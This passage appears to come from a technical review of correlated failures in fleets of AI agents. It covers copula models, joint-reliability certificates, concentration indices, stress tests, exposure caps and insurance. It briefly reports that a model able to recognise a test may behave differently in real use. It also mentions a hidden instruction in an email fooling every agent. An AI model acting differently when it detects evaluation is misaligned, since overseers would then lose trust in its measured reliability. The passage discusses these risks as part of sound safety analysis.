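The audit also removed the universal failures in the study's other mathematics, programming and science tests. The first release had counted 10 among 79 science questions with written answers, but most of those 10 made no sense without their multiple-choice options. At least one model correctly answered each of the 54 questions that did make sense without them. The original results therefore no longer support the idea that multiple choice hides joint failures. Across all the tests, only one universal failure remained, on a general-knowledge question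 that independent raters found ambiguous.

The correction is good news for anyone combining many different models, because at least one of the 67 was nearly always right, although a count of 0 in 330 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. The correction doesn't show that the Gaussian copula works, since the 2.3% prediction came from the same faulty grades. It is also weak evidence about a fleet of copies, which have far more in common than 67 different models do.

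A grading error can easily pass for a shared blind spot. Suppose 5% of a test's questions have faulty answer keys, and two models each fail 5% of the remaining questions independently. The models will appear to fail together on 5.2% of all questions, and φ will be 0.49 even though their real failures are unrelated. An operator who used that φ in a credit model would greatly overestimate the joint risk.

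#### Two fleets that look the same in pairs

The audit did not affect the study's mathematical point, which is that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail. The two joint distributions that Bhardwaj and colleagues construct for three agents show the same for success. The first follows a Gaussian copula. The second has the same individual and pairwise success rates, 60% and 46.5%, but makes success by all three as rare as those rates allow. The full distributions look like this:

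| Outcome | Gaussian copula | Constructed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Exactly two succeed | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 18.5% | 0% |
| None succeeds | 20.4% | 26.5% |

Which fleet is more reliable depends on how many agents have to succeed. The Gaussian fleet is more reliable if all three must succeed (39.2% against 33.0%), but the alternative is more reliable if two of three are enough (73.5% against 61.1%).

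Collecting more data of the same kind makes the problem worse. Suppose an operator fits a Gaussian copula to the individual and pairwise figures and wants a cautious estimate of how often all three agents succeed. The usual method subtracts a margin for sampling error from the estimate, chosen so that the resulting lower bound should be below the true value 95% of the time. This margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of missions.

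If the agents follow the constructed alternative, the estimate settles at 0.392, but the true value is 0.330. With 250 missions, the margin is roughly 0.05 and a typical bound is about 0.34, which is slightly too high. With 2,000 missions, the margin is about 0.02 and the bound is typically about 0.37. More missions shrink the margin but not the model's error of 0.062, so with enough missions the bound is almost certain to be too high. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for any fitted model whose estimate settles above the true reliability, and they checked it with 200 simulated datasets of each size.

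| Missions | Bound is valid, agents follow the Gaussian copula | Bound is valid, agents follow the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The method works almost exactly as intended when the copula is right, but a wrong copula narrows the operator's margin without warning. An earlier version of the experiment reported a collapse using data drawn from the Gaussian copula itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues corrected this because a correctly specified model can't show the effect of a wrong copula.

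Their alternative is a deliberate worst case, and nobody has shown that real agents behave that way. Their own data suggest that pairwise figures can sometimes be nearly enough to determine how often all the agents succeed together. Four agents on one model all succeeded on 53.3% of 717 missions, and the individual and pairwise results alone would have narrowed that figure to between 50.8% and 55.7%.

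Those agents failed often, however, and the uncertainty is relatively much larger for good ones. Consider three agents that each fail 1% of the time, with φ known to be exactly 0.5 for every pair:

| | Independent | φ = 0.5, failures come in threes or alone | φ = 0.5, failures nearly always come in twos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.0001% | 0.505% | 0.01% |
| Two-of-three vote fails | 0.03% | 0.505% | 1.495% |

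Agents could fail in twos if each pair shares a component that the third doesn't use, such as a database or a search tool. Whenever one of these components breaks, two of the three agents fail, and so does the vote. In this pattern, the vote fails more often than a single agent. If the agents share only a base model, failures in threes are more plausible, and the vote roughly halves the failure rate.

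Measuring φ therefore removes much of the error, but not all of it. Assuming independence underestimates the vote's failure rate by a factor of 17 to 50, while knowing φ narrows the possible rates to a range of about three to one. The chance that all three agents fail still has a range of fifty to one. The operator could find out whether failures come in twos or threes by counting triple failures. In 2,000 shared tasks, we would expect about ten if failures come in threes and probably none if they come in twos.

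Direct counting becomes harder as the fleet grows, because the events that matter, such as 50 failures among 100 agents, may never occur in the data. The operator then has to rely on a model again. The Gaussian copula is a risky choice because its probability of every agent failing at once falls towards zero as the fleet grows, even though a common shock that hits every agent stays just as likely.

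### Where the analogy breaks down

A bank can prepare for bad years by holding capital, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no real equivalent. Capital works because a dollar in reserve offsets a dollar of loss from any source. A $50,000 reserve covers 100 wrong refunds of $500 each, but it can't undo a leak of customer data. Safeguards are also poor substitutes for one another, since adding human reviewers doesn't make an irreversible action reversible.

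Small failure rates can be unacceptable when nobody can undo the harm. In another illustrative simulation, an irreversible transfer still got through human review in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions. At a million sessions a year, that would be about 660 transfers.

Models also change much faster than loans. A mortgage keeps its terms for decades, while OpenAI updated GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that their reliability guarantees apply only to the model versions, tasks and arrangement of agents that the operator tested, and that an upgrade invalidates the guarantees. Ang and colleagues add that once a provider retires a model, nobody can exactly reproduce the decisions made with it.

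How much this matters depends on how often the common factor changes. If it takes a new value every day, ten weeks of data contain 70 observations of it, compared with the seven five-year periods in Moody's corporate default data. If it changes only when the provider updates the model, ten weeks of data contain only one observation.

Agent fleets also have no market price that shows how much correlation people expect, because nobody trades slices of a fleet's failures. Traders could calculate the correlation implied by the price of a CDO tranche, which also helped to expose the credit model's faults. Insurance premiums might one day provide similar information, but only if insurers cover the large shared failures that some policies now exclude. The lack of a market price may matter less than it seems, because subprime mortgage bonds traded close to full value before they collapsed.

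An operator of agents can study joint failures by experiment, which a lender can't do with defaults. A bank can't observe the same borrower in a hundred different economies, or rerun a year with a different borrower. An operator can give every agent in the fleet the same task many times, change one model, and measure how joint failures change. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran all 30,820 missions in their campaign in about four hours. The rating agencies had to guess at correlations between mortgage bonds partly because they couldn't run experiments like these.

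But reruns reveal only the weaknesses that the chosen tasks touch. Attackers look for the weaknesses those tasks miss. Nagaraj and Lee also warn that a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in real use. And four hours of repeated missions are unlikely to include a bad update or an outage that hits the fleet once every few years.

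## Measuring and limiting joint failure in a fleet

An operator can learn a good deal about joint failure before fitting any copula, much of it by listing what the agents have in common.

### What to report beside the trust scores

Nagaraj and Lee recommend a register of agents, like the inventories that banks keep of their models. For each agent, the register records how many steps it takes between human checks, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how much it can reach. It also lists the base models, prompt templates, tool definitions and document collections that agents share, with version numbers. A new version of a shared part is a reason to test the agents again.

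The operator can use the register to calculate a concentration index for each shared part. The usual choice is the Herfindahl index, which squares the share of agents using each version and adds the results. It gives the chance that two agents picked at random use the same version, and it reaches 1 when every agent in the fleet uses the same one.

| Shared part | How 100 agents divide | Concentration index |
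|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50, 50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt template | 40, 30, 30 | 0.34 |
| Payment tool | 100 | 1.00 |

This company has split its fleet between two models but would still lose all 100 agents if the payment tool failed. Averaging the three indices would hide this dependence on one tool.

The index measures how much of a fleet one fault could reach, but not how often faults occur. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that manage clients' investments and tested whether provider concentration could forecast how far the agents' own selling would push down share prices. Across 240 simulated economies, provider concentration had no forecasting value. A different index, built from the agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices, explained 56% of the variation.

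To measure co-failure, the operator gives the agents identical tasks and counts the failures shared by pairs and larger groups. For each pair, the operator can report the share of failures in common and the odds ratio, the two measures Bhardwaj and colleagues used in the handoff experiment.

The more reliable two agents are, the more tasks it takes to test whether they fail together. If they never fail together in 300 tasks, the operator can be 95% confident only that they do so on less than about 1% of tasks. If each agent succeeds on 99% of tasks, that result doesn't rule out that whenever one fails, the other does too. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks with no joint failures.

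A stress test assumes that the shared part has already failed, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely that rare failure is. Suppose each of 100 agents gets five $50 refund requests an hour and normally approves one. If a faulty prompt made the agents approve all five, the company would lose an extra $20,000 an hour, or $200,000 over a ten-hour night.

Bank supervisors also use reverse stress tests, which start from a bank's failure and work back to its possible causes. If the refund company can afford to lose $100,000, it has five hours to notice the fault and stop the agents. Nagaraj and Lee consider reverse stress tests especially important for AI agents because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance.

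Some faults are easy to create on purpose. Trout and colleagues suggest "chaos testing", in which the operator corrupts one agent's output and checks whether the other agents contain the error or spread it. Software companies such as Netflix already test their systems this way.

### The effective number of agents

The effective number of independent agents summarises correlation in a single figure:

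effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)φ).

A fleet's effective size is the number of independent agents whose average failure rate would vary as much as the fleet's. For N = 100 agents, with a correlation of φ = 0.2 between any two agents' failures, it is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 4.8. Adding agents with the same correlation can't raise it above 1/φ, which is 5.

The operator doesn't have to measure every pair, because the effective number also equals p(1−p) divided by the variance of the fraction of agents that fail each day. If p is 1%, the daily number of failures has a standard deviation of about 1.0 for 100 independent agents and about 4.5 for 100 agents with an effective number of 4.8.

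This method needs only totals, so rival companies could measure their combined correlation without showing each other their data. In Kohli's design, each company adds up its own clients' standardised trades, and a central body sees only the grand total with random noise added. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise changed the estimated effective number by a median of 0.2%.

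Like Moody's diversity score, the effective number can mislead about extremes. It describes the spread of failures, and very different fleets can have the same spread. Here are three fleets of 100 agents, each with p = 1% and an effective number of about 5:

| Fleet | 20 or more fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent blocks of 20 identical agents | 1 day in 20 | 1 day in 10 billion |
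| Hard days, when each agent has a 50% chance of failing | 1 day in 122 | practically never |
| Outages that stop every agent | 1 day in 496 | 1 day in 496 |

An operator who took "five independent agents" literally would greatly overestimate how often moderately bad days occur. They would also dismiss a complete failure as impossible, although the outage fleet has one about every 16 months.

The effective number can also rise while the error from assuming independence gets worse, because φ falls as p falls in the Gaussian model. With ρ fixed at 0.2, 100 agents have an effective number of 11 if each fails 10% of the time, 30 at 1% and 63 at 0.1%. An effective number measured on deliberately hard tasks therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary work.

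### A guaranteed floor for joint reliability

Bhardwaj and colleagues certify joint reliability without choosing a copula. Their certificate is the lowest probability that all the agents succeed together that is consistent with what the operator has measured.

The earlier example of three agents shows the reasoning. Each succeeds on 60% of missions. From those scores alone, the guaranteed rate at which all three succeed is zero, because their failures could be spread so that at least one agent fails every time. The pairwise rate of 46.5% raises that floor. Within the 60% of missions on which agent 1 succeeds, agent 2 also succeeds on 46.5% of all missions, and so does agent 3. Those two sets have to overlap on at least

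46.5% + 46.5% − 60% = 33%

of missions, so all three agents succeed at least 33% of the time.

With four agents, each mission has 16 possible patterns of success and failure. A computer finds the assignment of probabilities to these patterns that makes all four agents least likely to succeed together while still fitting the measurements. To allow for sampling error, Bhardwaj and colleagues replace each measured rate with a range, wide enough to give 95% confidence that every range contains its true rate.

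They applied this to the four agents on one model that worked on the same 717 missions:

| What the operator measured | Guaranteed floor |
|---|---|
| Each agent and each pair (10 rates) | 0.2455 |
| Each agent, pair and triple (14 rates) | 0.4116 |
| Observed rate at which all four succeeded | 0.5328 |

Adding the triples raised the floor by almost 17 percentage points without any new missions. Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited sample. If the 14 rates were known exactly, the true figure would lie between 0.527 and 0.534.

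The certificate is most useful when the operator has tested pairs and triples of agents but never the whole group. Here all four agents had worked on the same missions, so counting their joint successes would have given a better lower limit, about 0.50.

The method also becomes unworkable for large groups. Fifty agents have about a quadrillion possible patterns, so an operator would have to certify small groups and combine the results, which weakens the guarantee. The method assumes that the missions are independent, too. When Bhardwaj and colleagues allowed for more clustering than they had found, by treating the 717 missions as 478, the floor fell to 0.385. Allowances of this kind don't cover a bad model update after the test.

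Operators also tend to watch a dashboard and stop testing once the numbers look good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a second certificate for this situation. To certify a success rate above 80%, for example, the operator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. The system earns the certificate if the score ever reaches 20.

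At a true success rate of 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. It then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks it. In 8,000 simulated runs with a success rate of exactly 80%, the score reached 20 in 4.7%.

The guarantee holds even if successes and failures come in clusters, as long as an unreliable system's chance of success on the next mission never exceeds 80%. But it concerns only past performance, so in one test the software issued a certificate after 14 missions and correctly left it in place through 340 consecutive failures. An operator who wants to know whether the fleet is working now needs a separate alarm.

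### Remedies and what they cost

The handoff experiment is only a rough guide to how well a different model would work as a checker, since its second agent wasn't reviewing the first. Gemma got its own part right on 13% of the missions that the first agent failed, compared with 8% for a second copy of Mistral Small and 3% for the weaker Ministral. A different model therefore helps only if it is good enough at the cases the first one gets wrong.

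Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and each wrong refund costs $50, for an average loss of 50 cents per refund. A checker that catches 8% of the errors saves 4 cents per refund, and one that catches 13% saves 6.5 cents. If each check costs 5 cents, only the second checker saves more than it costs.

Separating the fleet into isolated groups limits failures spreading from one agent to another, but a flaw in the shared base model still affects every group at once. Isolation also prevents agents in different groups from sharing records or handing each other work.

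Updating a fleet in stages can limit the loss from a bad update. Suppose the update makes each agent pay one wrong $50 refund an hour, and staff take two days to notice. Updating all 1,000 agents at once would cost $2.4 million, while starting with 50 would limit the loss to $120,000. Support for staging comes more from arithmetic like this and incidents such as the GPT-4o release than from experiments with agents.

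When the update is a security fix, staging leaves 950 agents with the known flaw for two more days. Staging also requires a provider that lets customers stay on an old version, and it can't reveal a fault that first appears after the whole fleet has updated.

**Exposure caps.** Limits on individual agents add up across a fleet, so the operator also needs a limit on the total. The refund company normally pays out $5,000 an hour. A cap of $10,000 an hour would not affect normal payouts and would cut the overnight loss caused by the faulty prompt from $200,000 to $50,000. After a product recall, though, the same cap would block genuine refunds. It also would not limit harm that doesn't involve payments, such as a data leak.

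### Remedies tested in a simulated market

Kohli's simulation compares several remedies under the same conditions. Each client has an agent that forms a view of 20 American shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Half of the agents sell when volatility rises above a limit, and 30% halve their shareholdings after a 15% loss. The simulation measures joint damage as the fall in the market caused by the agents' own trading, over the worst 1% of five-day periods. That fall grew from 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market to 2.16% when they managed 15%.

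The table shows the effect of each remedy when agents manage 5% of the market and one provider supplies about 80% of those agents. Client welfare is the yearly return adjusted for risk.

| Remedy | Change in joint damage | Change in client welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | none | no clear change |
| Much more personalised views | +6% | +0.41 |
| Heavy random noise in each agent's view | +12% | −2.26 |
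| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Varied risk settings | −52% | no clear change |
| Cap on the agents' total trading on busy days | −35% | no clear change |
| Spread trades, varied settings and the cap together | −63% | +0.36 |

The combination reduced joint damage by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. Its effect on clients varied much more, so the results support "no measurable cost" more strongly than a benefit. The strictest trading cap alone reduced the damage by 59% but was active on more than half of all days. The combination used a looser cap, which was active on only 0.7% of days because the other two remedies had already prevented most of the rush.

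Diversifying the providers failed because the models differed mainly on which shares to buy. These differences moved money between shares, while the automatic risk rules caused the market-wide selling. Kohli concludes that operators and regulators should vary the rules instead of the models.

That conclusion depends partly on how the simulation works. The risk rules are ordinary code and are the same for every provider, so changing providers could hardly have stopped the selling they caused. Real language models might respond to a falling market differently from each other, or they might all sell. The simulation doesn't test this, because its agents follow fixed formulas and only the correlation of their views comes from measurements of real models. It does show that an operator could pay for ten models and leave the main cause of joint failure in place.

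Diversity worked much better against a fault in one provider. Kohli fed false, pessimistic information to all the agents of a single provider for five days. The market fell 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% when it served 40%, and 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell about 1.2% regardless of concentration. Combining the three remedies cut that fall roughly in half.

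### The limits of model diversity

Even unlimited diversity leaves a fleet far from independent if the models think alike. Kohli derives the effective number of independent decision-makers for a very large population of agents:

1 / [(1−h)(c + (1−c)H)].

H is the concentration index for providers. The parameter h, set at 0.4, is the share of each agent's view that comes from its own client. The parameter c, set at 0.48 based on Ross and colleagues' trading experiment, is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all models.

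| Market | H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots, September 2026 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| Companies' spending on models, December 2025 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited equal providers | 0 | 3.5 |

Millions of clients would therefore get only as much diversity as two to four independent advisers would provide. The exact numbers depend on the assumed value of h, but there is a ceiling whenever c is above zero. Changing only the vendor may achieve even less, since it had no consistent effect in the handoff experiment once the models differed.

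Agents can also acquire a common factor from each other, as in the earlier hypothetical fleet whose agents share no model but respond to each other more strongly under stress. Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding agents can't diversify this risk away. Suppose each agent would lose $100 by itself and, as in the earlier fleet, its response to the others adds 10% of their average loss in normal times and 60% under stress. In a large fleet, the average loss A in normal times satisfies A = 100 + 0.1A, which gives about $111. Under stress, A = 100 + 0.6A, which gives $250.

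Differences between the models don't prevent that jump, because good and bad luck already cancel out across a large fleet. The agents share the stress and the way they respond to it. Nagaraj and Lee therefore suggest varying the environment in which agents interact. For example, an operator might prevent some agents from seeing what the others are doing.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee make a stronger claim about irreversible harm, such as a transfer that nobody can recover. They argue that review and recovery can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so the agent has to lose the ability to cause the harm.

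Their proof for a single agent uses the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Suppose an irreversible loss of at least $50,000 occurs in 0.59% of sessions. All of those sessions fall within the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least

$50,000 × 0.59% / 1% = $29,500.

If the company can tolerate an average loss of only $2,500, it can't meet that limit by recovering more of its other losses. In the paper's example, the cheapest acceptable design makes about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible, even though prevention is the most expensive control per unit.

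For a fleet, they prove that the corresponding floor doesn't fall as the number of agents grows. Only prevention, or exposing fewer agents to the same fault, lowers it. Moving half the agents to a second model may not lower it if that model has equally frequent faults of its own, as in the earlier comparison of one model with two.

The proof assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this has to be justified for each system. If review stops a fraction q of these actions, the floor is multiplied by 1−q. Stopping 90% would lower the floor from $29,500 to $2,950, which is still too high, and stopping about 92% would be enough. But this floor counts each loss at the $50,000 minimum. With the larger losses in their simulation, the average was about $148,000, and review would have to stop more than 98% of these actions.

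A review process that works well on normal days may stop a much smaller share of bad transfers when the whole fleet fails. Suppose staff can examine 100 transfers a day and stop 95% of the bad ones they examine. If a shared fault produces 1,000 bad transfers in a day and unexamined transfers go through, staff stop only 95 bad transfers, and q, the share stopped, falls to 9.5%.

If transfers wait until someone approves them, a backlog causes delay instead of loss. Nagaraj and Lee would count a separate approval process outside the agent's control as prevention, so part of the disagreement over whether review can work is about definitions. The practical question is whether an action goes ahead or waits when nobody has time to review it.

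One fairly simple safeguard is the "rule of two" described by Trout and colleagues, under which an agent may have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. An agent that reads customers' emails and their private records, for instance, could not send anything out. A hidden instruction in an email might still fool every agent in the fleet, but none of them could leak the records. The drawback is that some useful jobs need all three abilities.

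### What insurers and financial supervisors do now

Insurers mostly limit their exposure to shared failures instead of pricing it. Many older cyber and general liability policies cover AI losses without mentioning AI, but insurers are now adding exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. According to Trout and colleagues, large insurers such as W. R. Berkley have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

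A few specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover, with limits of up to $50 million. The largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. Some policies also exclude losses from failures at the base model's supplier. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion for now because nobody can yet price that risk. An operator can therefore insure against one agent's mistake more easily than against the same mistake by the whole fleet.

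Such exclusions may be hard to apply. After an agent makes a wrong payment, the insurer has to establish whether the base model failed or the customer configured the agent badly, and the records may not show which. The parties may also disagree about whether a thousand similar errors are one loss or a thousand. In a dispute over billions of dollars, insurers fought over whether the attacks on the two World Trade Center towers were one event or two.

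Low policy limits protect an insurer only if it also controls its total exposure. A thousand policies with a limit of $10 million each could still cost $10 billion if one flaw led every customer to claim the full amount. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track which models, cloud companies and tools their customers share, and say that nobody does this systematically. They also call for catastrophe models, like those for hurricanes, that estimate the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years.

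They propose that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England develop scenarios, and that the council of the Lloyd's insurance market track exposure across its members. The lead author's employer develops a certification standard for agents, so it would gain from a larger insurance market. But the case for counting shared suppliers doesn't depend on that standard.

Financial supervision has a similar gap because much of it works one institution at a time. US guidance from 2011 covers how each bank should identify, measure and control its own model risk. Supervisory stress tests check whether a bank could survive a severe economic scenario. A bank could follow the guidance and pass the stress tests even if its agents ran on the same model as every competitor's.

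Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that checking a company's conduct afterwards is a poor way to control agents whose actions are hard to predict. They add that nobody in the supply chain sees the whole risk. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and a bank that uses the agent may never hear of those weaknesses. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but extend regulation to the developers and the companies that adapt the models.

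The UK Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review, which Reed and colleagues cite, warns that regulators may be unable to identify who is responsible for a decision delegated to an agent. That would make it harder to assign blame after a joint failure, but assigning blame for each bank's agent would still not measure how correlated the agents' failures are.

Supervisors do have one control that acts on joint failure whatever its cause. When the US stock market falls 7%, trading halts across the whole market. Kohli considers these halts necessary but late, and proposes that supervisors also collect data on the agents' combined trading across companies, so they could see synchronised selling before prices fell that far.
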